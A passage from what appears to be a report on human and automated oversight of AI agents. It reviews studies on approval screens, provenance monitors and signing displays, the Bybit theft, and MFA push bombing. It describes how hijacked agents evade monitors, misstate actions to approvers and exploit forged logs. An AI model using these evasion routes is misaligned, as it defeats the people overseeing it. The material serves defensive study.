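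The better screens took about twice as long to use. At the median times, an officer working without a break could decide about 220 requests an hour with the conventional prompt and 108 with the ledger. Closer supervision can have other drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing agents on deceptive web pages and found that oversight helped avoid the traps but narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

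The ledger did not reduce approvals of requests whose violations depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain a chain such as an air-defense feed that passes through two intermediate servers before it reaches the one the agent would isolate. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of the chain or a step-by-step derivation.

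These rates are not forecasts for a headquarters, where harmful requests would be far rarer than one in two.

### Tracing a file without the agent's account

The ledger's description of an attachment is only as accurate as the record it is based on. The ledger's recorder logs each tool call the agent issues, with its actual arguments and effects, and does not use the agent's explanation.

From these records, the software works out each file's lineage, meaning the sources it came from. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the sources of every input the recorder observed. If L(x) is the set of sources behind x, and the agent used both the invoices and the vendor's note to write the report, the rule is:

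L(report.csv) ⊇ L(invoices) ∪ L(vendor note)

The report's lineage includes at least the full lineage of the invoices and the note. This rule keeps a sensitive source from dropping out of the record unnoticed, whether or not the agent copied text from both.

Lineage alone can't settle the invoice case, because legitimate summary totals also come from the raw rows. The software has to check how the agent derived the file, particularly whether it added up the rows or copied them. That is hard when a language model does the rewriting. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that models paraphrase and combine their inputs, which can erase labels showing where the data came from. Treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted would be safer, but it could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

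Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's restriction. It returns "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to judge the action, "violation" if the effect would break the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

The headquarters example shows why "unknown" should be kept separate. Suppose the air-defense feed moved to an ordinary file server through a script that the recorder doesn't cover. If the software treated missing evidence as permission, the duty officer would see a clean record, and an attacker could hide a violation by routing one step through an unrecorded tool. If it treated missing evidence as a violation, officers would receive unsupported accusations and might learn to ignore them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of how information flows through agents, notes that tracking guarantees hold only where there is tracking,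 and that tracking rarely covers everything.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests, wrongly allowed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It therefore missed 5.8%, or 10.8% if the unknowns count as misses. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, and it falsely flagged 5 of 120 legitimate requests. The harmful requests were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they were less varied than 120 separate attacks would be. The monitor caught fewer cumulative violations under harder conditions, flagging 60 of the 80 when the researchers used an attack strategy adapted to evade it and 51 when part of the record was missing.

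The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. Without blocking, the models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 runs. When the software blocked both violations and unknowns, those counts fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues propose that software block the clear violations and send the unknowns to a person, stating what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of a duty officer's time than having her look for violations the software has already found. This approach requires that the attacker cannot alter the restriction, the recorder or the screen, which is hard to guarantee against a capable enemy.

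### Faster review and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found this in the last of three studies of Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's ordinary step-by-step log. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

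In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished work from one of three types of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summary types. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a hijacked agent's process could look reasonable too.

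The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked the checklist to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the log to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new display. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers.

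When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 on a seven-point scale with the old display to 4.82 with the new one. There were only 11 such answers per display, so this increase suggests a possible risk but doesn't establish it.

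The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. An injected action could receive check marks the same way.

The ledger avoids this problem because it doesn't use the agent's account or show a verdict. In the ledger study, participants' stated confidence also matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. But every consequence statement they saw was correct. In practice, the monitor would sometimes miss a violation, and the officer would then see an incomplete statement in the same authoritative format. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers notice.

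### When to ask

The timing of prompts determines which actions a person sees. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of user checks as a problem of saving time. In its model, one wrong step spoils everything after it. If each step has a probability p of being right, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. The shopping task had eight steps with p = 0.875, so the agent would finish without an error only about 34% of the time.

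Frequent checks take time, but late checks make errors take longer to fix, because the user has to search every step since the last check and the agent has to redo everything from the error onward. The paper's algorithm works backward from the end of the task. For each possible starting point, it chooses the next check that minimizes the expected total time spent confirming, searching and redoing.

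In a test of this schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each type of task once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late.

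This is good evidence for checking ordinary work along the way, but weak evidence about security, because the study measured time rather than harmful actions stopped, and the errors were ordinary agent mistakes. The model also treats every earlier step as correct once a user has confirmed the current state. In the headquarters, the duty officer might confirm that everything looks normal just after the agent has moved the air-defense feed, and under the schedule she would never review that move.

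The schedule also includes fewer confirmations where the agent is usually right, which would help an attacker who hijacks a reliable agent. It measures the harm of an error by the time spent redoing work, but redoing work cannot undo a leak. Zhou and colleagues recognize this last problem and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Rules written in advance

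Users could also settle some decisions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) helps explain why this can fail. In its 113-person experiment, user-written rules blocked less overreach than the alternatives.

In August 2026, participants who did not work in software supervised an assistant through 18 scripted actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer forwarded to them, including all seven that went beyond the request. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

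People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, while people who wrote rules blocked 40%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Yan had preregistered the outcomes, but added 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment had ended. The gap was similar in the original randomized sample, at 25.0 points. The rule-writers also blocked less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

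The rules did little because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked. The clearest case is private data, which no task required the assistant to read. Choosing "never" would have blocked all of that overreach without interfering with any task, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". When the assistant later asked those 23 to let it read private messages, 17 agreed.

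Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. This gap overstates the difference, because people who chose "never" had already removed some requests they would probably have refused. But counting the actions that rules handled automatically, about 60% of all overreach still went ahead in the rule-writing group, so it was less protected. Yan's study can't show why, though having written rules may have made people feel that the system had already screened the requests. Rule-writers did not report feeling less in control than the other groups.

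The assistant overreached without any injection, and much of the overreach was mild, so the approval rates are weak evidence of how often officers would approve an attack. An "ask" rule adds no protection beyond the judgment of the person who answers. A commander who never wants an agent to isolate an air-defense server should prohibit the action outright, so that the agent cannot request approval for it. Prohibitions can also block necessary work, as "never" rules did for 11 required actions in the experiment, so they suit a short list of critical machines better than a broad category.

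### Accurate records of false information

Even the ledger would not reveal that log entries had been forged to make the air-defense server look infected. If standing orders permit isolating infected servers, the officer's screen would accurately quote that order, name the exact server, and list the three log entries behind the request, which she could open and read. The monitor would return "allowed" because the agent used an approved source and proposed a permitted response.

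AuthGraph, a provenance defense described in *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), has this limit. It checks which tool supplied each value in an agent's action. Its developers acknowledge that the check will pass if an attacker poisons the data behind a trusted tool, because the value did come from that tool.

Protecting the log from later changes wouldn't help either. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that tamper-evident records can show that an entry has changed, but not that its content is harmful. If an intruder tricks the logging software into writing a false entry, there is no later change to detect.

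The ledger could still show the officer that all three entries came from the same log, which would give her a reason to look for evidence from another source.

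## The Bybit theft and the false signing screen

Everything shown on the four screens in that study was accurate. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by putting false information on the screen. Three executives each approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, and their approvals gave the thieves control of one of those accounts. No AI agent took part, but the executives, like a duty officer, depended on software to show them what they were approving.

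### Three approvals of a disguised transaction

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline. The wallet ran on software from Safe and released funds only after three authorized people signed the same transaction with their private keys. Many in the industry thought such arrangements were among the safest available, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*.

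On the evening of February 21, Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was at home in Singapore when he opened a link sent through Safe and approved the transfer. Thirty minutes later, his chief financial officer called to tell him all the ether was gone (*A $1.5 billion hack*, Oman Observer, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times).

Zhou was the last of the three to sign. In his account, as summarized by the blockchain security company CertiK, the web address was really Safe's and the page showed the correct destination and transaction data. But he signed a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. They then emptied the wallet, taking about 401,000 ether and some other assets.

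The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. According to Bybit (2025), the two firms it hired to investigate, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe's team also concluded that the attackers had compromised one of its developers' computers (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Bybit had an obvious interest in tracing the attack to Safe, but Safe had a strong reason to deny it, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the attack came through Safe.

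The attackers altered the code behind Safe's web page so that the changes took effect only for Bybit and one other account, probably the attackers' own. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia found the altered code on every computer Bybit's signers had used for the transaction. Two minutes after the malicious transaction went through, the attackers restored the clean code. Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual, and Bybit could not rely on the screen's past accuracy to judge whether it was accurate that day. A duty officer who has used the same approval screen for months without trouble cannot rely on that record either.

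### The second screen

Zhou also had a separate signing device made by Ledger. Such devices hold a private key and have their own small screen, which a false web page can't simply redraw. A few days later, Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked how the attackers had got past that check when there were several signers.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), a study from the security firm NCC Group, reconstructs what such devices would have displayed. Some models would have listed the transaction's fields, mostly as long strings of characters. Others couldn't interpret this kind of transaction, so their owners would have had to sign blind. The most important difference from a normal transfer was one field that had changed from 0 to 1. Even a signer who noticed it might have accepted it, because Bybit had approved a legitimate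 transaction with the same setting in January. The attackers had also named their operation "transfer".

Zhou said he didn't check the data on the device before signing, so even a readable display might not have prevented the theft. But people have little reason to check a screen they can't interpret. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) explains that developers built wallet signing for computers to verify, not for people to read.

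A readable version of the malicious transaction would probably have made him stop, because he expected to send a large sum to his own company's wallet. According to Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction, the transaction moved no ether and was addressed to a program that Bybit had never used.

Bybit also had a warning. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, by showing its staff legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to their signing devices. Those thieves had infected the staff's own computers, but the Bybit attackers didn't need to, so better protection of the signers' computers would not have prevented the Bybit theft.

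### Why three signers did little better than one

A requirement for several approvals works well when the approvers make different mistakes. Suppose an action needs n approvals. Each approver who sees an accurate screen misses a bad request with probability q, independently of the others. With probability c, the attacker controls the source that all the screens rely on, and then everyone approves. The chance that a bad request gets through is

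P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With invented values of c = 5% and q = 20%, one approver lets through 24% of bad requests, three let through 5.8%, and six let through 5.0%. Adding more approvers after that barely lowers the rate, so the only useful improvement is to give at least one approver a different source.

Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, make the same point about groups of signers who all trust one compromised approval service. Their proposed protocol needs every group that can authorize a payment to include at least one honest participant who independently checks the transaction.

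If the headquarters requires three officers to approve isolating an air-defense server, but all three read the agent's summary on the same system, they are in the position of Bybit's executives. Each may also be reassured by the other two signatures. It would be better for one officer to read the actual command from the network controller and another to telephone the server's crew.

### What you see is what you sign

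Bybit lacked a property that security engineers call "what you see is what you sign", which means that a person's approval covers exactly what the screen showed. This fails whenever someone who benefits from a mismatch controls the display, so the usual remedy is a trusted display that takes its contents from the transaction itself.

European payment law includes a rule called dynamic linking. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), the rule requires that anyone making a remote payment see the amount and the payee during authentication. The approval code must be valid only for that amount and payee, so changing either one invalidates it.

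Suppose a tenant is paying €900 in rent from a laptop, and malware on the laptop tries to redirect the money to a thief. Her bank's phone app shows the amount and the payee, and when she approves the payment, it generates a code from both. If the malware changes the payee before the request reaches the bank, the thief's name appears on her phone and she can refuse. If it changes the payee after she approves, the bank rejects the payment because the code no longer matches, whereas it would have accepted a code that only proved her identity.

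Bybit had half of this protection, because each signature was mathematically tied to one exact transaction and nobody could have reused it for another. But the signers had not seen that transaction in a form they understood, so they approved the thieves' version without realizing it.

The amount and payee are enough to confirm a rent payment, but many other actions require more detail. A transaction can hand over control of a wallet without moving any money, so Syed and colleagues would send such changes through a separate approval process. A display for an agent's actions likewise has to show every argument that affects the outcome. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss, as asked, but also blind-copies an attacker. A screen that showed only the main recipient and the attachment would be accurate but would not reveal the blind copy.

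### What changed in wallets after the theft

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced its credentials and promised an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify. Rivas and colleagues also infer that Safe's server had a more basic weakness and accepted signatures that didn't match the transaction on display. After the theft, Safe added a check for this, and the researchers confirmed that the server now rejects such a mismatch. Software can make that comparison without relying on anyone's attention, so the safeguard would have been especially easy to add earlier.

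Progress on readable displays took longer. In May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, launched an open standard called Clear Signing. Wallets that use it can show a sentence instead of strings of code. In an example from Adrian's *Ethereum Foundation startet „Clear Signing“ für mehr Sicherheit*, the user reads that she is swapping 1,000 units of one currency for at least 0.42 units of another. Ledger and several other wallet makers support the standard.

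If one of those sentences is false, it could mislead people more effectively than unreadable code. Each service's developers supply the descriptions, and independent security researchers can review them in a public registry, according to COINTURK's *Ethereum Foundation bazı cüzdanlarla “Clear Signing” güvenlik standardını başlattı*. The one-sentence summary in the consent ledger of Hossain and colleagues carries the same risk.

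Faridi (2026), in *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw*, reports that some of Ledger's readable signing screens also had a timing flaw. A malicious application could send competing commands while the user was reading, which might have changed the data awaiting signature.

Wallet makers' improvements also can't help if the thief bypasses the approver. At the end of October 2026, Binance lost an estimated $6.3 billion, more than four times Bybit's loss, although it said partners had helped freeze about $3 billion. According to its preliminary account, reported in The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), the attacker used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit unauthorized withdrawals. If that is right, the attacker may not have needed to deceive a human signer.

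### When the agent writes the approval prompt

When a hijacked agent writes the approval prompt, the adversary may influence what the approver sees without tampering with the display software. Kodathala and colleagues cite security researchers who showed that coding assistants can misstate a pending action to the person approving it.

Fifteen current language models acted as automated approvers in a test of the blind-copy example. All 15 approved the email when given the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient. All 15 refused when given a card that separate software had produced from the actual email command. Across the wider set of attacks, the models caught 30% without the trusted card and 98% with it. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

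No people took part, so these figures don't predict how often a duty officer would refuse. The models also processed everything they were shown, unlike Zhou. The result still shows how much information the agent's description can leave out, because the attack and the approvers were the same in both conditions.

In these experiments, the card mattered more than a second device. Approval on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine. A phone would still be safer if the attacker controlled that machine, but the main weakness remains if the phone displays the agent's summary.

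### What a military display can vouch for

The payment rule suggests what an officer would need to see before approving an agent's action. No military standard for such a display appears to be public, but four fields would provide much of the necessary information.

| Field | What a trusted display can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Target coordinates | The order awaiting release contains this location | Who or what is there |
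| Affected system | The command will act on this exact machine | Whether the machine is infected |
| Authority | This commander issued this order, and it covers this type of action | Whether the facts meet the order's conditions |
| Source of the claim | The report of an infection came from this log at this time | Whether the report is true |

The agent must not fill in any of these fields. Software that the agent cannot tamper with would take the coordinates from the order that the weapon will receive, the machine's identity from the network controller, and the authority from a signed copy of the order. The source would come from provenance tracking, like that used for the consent ledger. The agent could still add an explanation in a box marked as unverified.

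The fields also have to be readable. A ten-digit grid reference is as easy to skip as the strings on a signing device, so the display should mark the point on a map and name the nearest protected site. The attacker must not be able to alter the map or the list of sites either.

This would defeat the direct equivalent of the Bybit theft, in which the agent says it will isolate an ordinary workstation but its command targets the air-defense server. The officer would see the server's name and could refuse.

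The right-hand column of the table is harder to deal with. Bybit's signers knew what they wanted to do, so an accurate, readable screen would have let them check the transaction against their intention. The same check protects the tenant only if she is right about where her rent should go. If a thief convinces her by email that the landlord has changed banks, she will enter the thief's account herself. Her phone will show the account she expects, and the code will be valid for exactly that payment.

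An officer who reviews an agent's proposals is more like the tenant who received the false notice, because forged log entries can persuade her too that the server should be isolated. Like the consent ledger, an accurate screen can show her which claim to check, but she has to check it somewhere else.

A spending cap can limit the damage even after everyone has been fooled. Syed and colleagues' protocol enforces one separately from its check on the customer's instructions. The software admits a new request only if U + x ≤ B, where U is the amount already committed in a period, x is the new request and B is the cap. When the researchers compromised the source of the customer's instructions in a simulation, malicious requests passed the check, but the cap still limited the total. The simulation used synthetic requests in a simplified model rather than a working exchange.

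A headquarters could set a similar limit by configuring the network controller to take no more than one air-defense server offline at a time, whatever the agent requests and the officer approves. Syed and colleagues warn that a cap which resets every hour lets losses build up over many hours, so the limit would have to count servers that are still offline. This would prevent an enemy from shutting down the whole network through one deceived officer, but it wouldn't help if the enemy needed only one server offline for ten minutes.

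## Push-notification logins and the flooding of approvers

An employee who gets a login request on her phone has an easier decision than Bybit's executives had. The request is short and usually accurate, and she knows whether she is trying to log in. Even so, attackers have broken into companies by sending such requests until somebody accepted one.

Push-notification logins are a form of multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The user enters her name and password, the login service sends a notification to her phone, and she taps "approve" or "deny". *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that anyone who has the password can trigger these requests, so a thief can send hundreds in a short time. The account owner may approve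 one by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because she assumes it came from her own login. Security staff call this MFA fatigue or push bombing.

Ordinary use also gets people into the habit of approving quickly. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analyzed 16,851 push logins at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all by students. The median time from a correct password to an approval was about seven seconds, including the time to reach for the phone. Approving that quickly is reasonable for someone who has just typed her own password, but a request triggered by a thief can look much the same.

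### The Uber breach

In September 2022, an attacker used this method to get into the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware on a contractor's personal device had exposed the contractor's company password, which the attacker probably bought on the dark web. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

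The attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools such as the messaging service Slack. The attacker posted a message to the whole company, made some internal sites display a graphic image, and downloaded Slack messages and information from an invoicing tool. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases holding customers' payment details and trip histories. It published these findings within days, while still investigating.

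The contractor withheld approval several times before giving it. If an attacker can easily repeat a request, a reviewer who usually refuses may only delay the attack. Each unexpected request was also a sign that someone else had the password. Uber credits its monitoring with identifying the incident quickly, but doesn't mention any alarm triggered by the requests before the successful login.

### How often people accept

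Microsoft observed about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023 but didn't report how many succeeded. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022), Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. He attributed the figure to the company's own studies but didn't give their size or method.

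Cisco, which owns the login service Duo, has published a higher figure. *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*, from its threat research group Talos, reports that users accepted 5% of 15,000 push attacks recorded between June 2023 and May 2024. One attack could include several requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, an attack with five requests would succeed about 4.9% of the time, so the two figures may be consistent, although they come from different companies and users.

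In Talos's data, most people who accepted a fraudulent request had received between one and five, and very few had received 20 to 50. Attackers therefore seem to rely more on timing than on wearing people down. In the United States, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many employees are logging in and could mistake an attacker's request for their own. Persistence may still help, though, because attackers have no reason to continue once someone accepts, and Talos doesn't report how many requests the people who held out received.

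These users did far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused only about 14% of the dangerous commands. But if 1% of users accepted a fraudulent request, a thief with 1,000 stolen passwords would still get into about ten accounts, and one may be enough to reach the rest of a company's network. The thief can also choose whom to try, when and how often. In the first quarter of 2024, accepted fraudulent requests were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Talos's response team handled.

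### Number matching

With number matching, the login page shows a number, and the user must type it into the app on her phone to approve the request. If a thief is logging in, the number appears on his screen, so she can't let him in by tapping without thinking. Microsoft's version uses two digits, so a random guess would be right only about once in a hundred tries. Each request also has a new number, and sending more of them gains the thief little. He could still phone her, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number, but then he has to deceive her in conversation instead of waiting for her to approve a request by mistake.

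Weinert reported that in live customer environments, number matching and added context (the app's name and the login's approximate location) "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled." He gave no before-and-after counts and reported the two changes together, so the effect of number matching alone is unknown. A large effect is plausible, though, because the attack depends on users approving logins they did not start, and number matching blocks that mistake.

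Microsoft began enforcing number matching for users of its Authenticator app in 2023. That November, Microsoft (2023) reported that the change had thwarted fatigue attacks, but that hackers could still annoy users with notifications and use these as a pretext for contacting them. It had therefore stopped sending notifications for logins that looked risky, such as those from an unfamiliar location, though a real user can still find the request by opening the app. By then, Microsoft had held back more than 6 million notifications and believed that hackers had caused the vast majority.

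Research on login notices, which tell an owner that somebody has logged in to her account, also supports sending fewer messages. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that over 90% of participants did not want a notice at every login, and recommends sending one only when the service suspects malicious activity. Microsoft, by contrast, holds back approval requests for suspicious logins. Both policies make sense, because a notice only informs the owner, while an approval request also lets her approve a thief's login. However, if the service hides the request, she isn't warned that her password has been stolen, so the service itself has to respond to the theft.

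### What attackers did next

CISA recommended number matching only as an interim measure, because it does not stop phishing. In an attacker-in-the-middle attack, the victim enters her password on a fake login page, which relays it to the real service. The fake page can also relay the real service's number back to her, and she types it into her phone because she is trying to log in and expects the request. The attacker's server then captures her session cookie, the data that keeps her logged in, and uses it to enter her account. Talos describes a phishing kit, Tycoon 2FA, that captures cookies this way.

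Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) reports that criminals and state hackers have also adopted device code phishing. The attacker starts a login on his own device, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on the real login page. Here too, the approver has to supply a code from the requester's screen, but the protection fails because the attacker sends her the code.

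Other attackers avoid the account's owner. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* reports that device compromise rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering malicious devices. Push attacks also continued. Nearly a third of that year's MFA spray attacks, which try many accounts, targeted companies' software for managing identities and access. An attacker who gets into that software may be able to change other people's permissions or the login rules.

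Phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Some of that increase could come from a change in how intrusions were classified, since the share for social engineering fell from 15% to 7% over the same period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026). Together, the two categories rose from 22% to 30%.

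Officials now prefer phishing-resistant methods, which leave less to the user's judgment. A passkey or physical security key holds a secret that works only for the web address where it was registered. The browser supplies the current page's address, so a fake page can't get a valid login even if it fools the user. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) calls these methods the "gold standard" and lists push bombing as not applicable to them. Smart cards, including the US military's common access card, also qualify, so a duty officer may already log in with one. Microsoft (2026) still counts phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards against cyberattacks.

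The statistic usually cited for phishing-resistant MFA is poor evidence that it works better than weaker forms. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) promotes it with the claim that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* (2025), and weaker forms of MFA also stop most of those. The better argument for passkeys is that they remove the approval a thief needs from the owner. They don't protect a session cookie stolen after login, or stop an administrator from registering an attacker's device.

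### What carries over to agents

Unlike an account's owner, a duty officer often can't tell from her own knowledge whether a request is right. She also can't safely ignore it. In Duo's data, fraudulent logins most often failed because nobody responded within 60 seconds. Ignoring a fraudulent login does the account's owner no harm, but an unanswered isolation request could leave a real intruder on the network. The officer will therefore probably approve a larger share of bad requests than the 1% to 5% in the login figures.

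Stronger logins don't solve this problem. A passkey can protect the officer's account, but a hijacked agent is already inside the network and sends its requests with its own valid access.

Limits on repeated requests are easier to adopt. Talos found that universities were poor targets for MFA spray attacks, partly because many of them lock accounts and limit login attempts. After an officer refuses to isolate a server, the approval software could block further requests to isolate it unless they include evidence from a new source. The software would have to recognize requests by their effect, since a hijacked agent could reword the request or propose disabling the server's network port instead. The block should also cover requests to any other officer on duty, because attackers who fail with one user tend to try the next. A cap on all requests would be riskier, since an enemy could use up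 the allowance with trivial alarms and block a legitimate request.

Refusals can also help reveal an attack. CISA advises organizations to investigate denied login requests, because the service sends them only after someone has entered the correct password. Microsoft lets organizations automate part of the response. If a risky login is not approved, the software raises the user's risk level and can require a new password, which stops anyone with the old password from sending more requests. Similarly, a headquarters could suspend an agent's power to act after an officer refuses a request involving a protected server, and have someone examine what the agent had been reading.

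That alarm would be less reliable than the one for logins. A login request that the owner didn't start usually means someone else has the password, but an agent sometimes proposes a bad action without being compromised. A real intrusion can also produce a burst of legitimate requests. If every burst suspended the agent, an enemy could disable it by staging a noisy attack. Repeated attempts to isolate the same server after a refusal would be a better trigger than the total number of requests.

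Number matching is harder to adapt to agent approvals. If the officer had to type the server's name, she could copy it from the agent's request, which would show only that she had read the name. Number matching works for logins because the number comes from another screen. For a protected server, the approval software could display a new code on the console of the crew that runs the server, and the officer would have to phone the crew to get the code. The call would give the crew a chance to object. The code would have to be valid for only one exact request, and the agent must not be able to read the crew's console.

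A hurried crew might read out the code without asking why the officer needed it. A stricter version would require a fact relevant to the agent's claim, such as the number of outside connections that a separate sensor has recorded for the server. If the agent reported traffic to a hostile address and the sensor showed none, the officer would have a reason to refuse. Nobody appears to have tested this check on people who supervise agents. It would probably take minutes, so a headquarters could use it only for its most important servers. An enemy who had also compromised the sensor could still supply the expected number.

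## Alert fatigue in security operations centres

Calling a server's crew before isolating the server may take several minutes, and network defenders rarely have that long for each decision. Most large organizations give this work to a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches for intrusions and responds to them. SOC analysts receive more warnings than they can investigate, and most concern harmless activity. Alert fatigue is the resulting loss of attention and accuracy. At Target in 2013 and 3CX in 2023, people dismissed correct warnings about malware that software could have blocked automatically.

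### From an alert to a response

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department contacts an address that hackers have used before. A network sensor sends an alert to the central system of the security operations centre (SOC), which collects alerts and logs from across the organization. The system adds background, such as known weaknesses in the laptop's software, and shows the case to an analyst, who decides whether the threat is real. In a typical SOC, first-tier analysts sort the alerts, the second tier investigates the serious ones, and the third looks for intruders that no alert has revealed (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*).

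The analyst's decision depends heavily on local knowledge. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. One described a surge of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told the SOC about. Another, whose company monitors other organizations' networks, said that security classifications can prevent an analyst from seeing a customer's network diagrams. At an in-house SOC in the British defense sector, an analyst unsure about an alert could turn around and ask the manager, who sat three feet away. Classification might also keep information from a military duty officer, who may have no such manager nearby to ask.

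If the alert looks real, three responses are common. Security software can isolate the laptop by cutting its network connections, usually leaving one open so that staff can examine the machine. The login service can disable the user's account, or a firewall can block traffic to the suspicious address. If there is a human gate, the software prepares the action and waits for approval. Otherwise, it acts immediately and notifies the analyst, who can reverse a mistaken action.

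Many SOCs write playbooks, which are instructions for handling each type of alert. Kersten (2023) notes that these are hard to keep up to date, and that some SOCs follow them so strictly that the first-tier analyst is "essentially reduced to an automaton". If the people confirming an AI agent's actions worked this way, the confirmation step would add a delay but little judgment.

Some analysts also lack the authority to act. A lead analyst at one monitoring company told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but not shut down communications. Another interviewee said security teams exist to keep systems available "above all else", because outages lead to fines. A team with those incentives will hesitate to isolate important systems.

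### What "99% false positives" refers to

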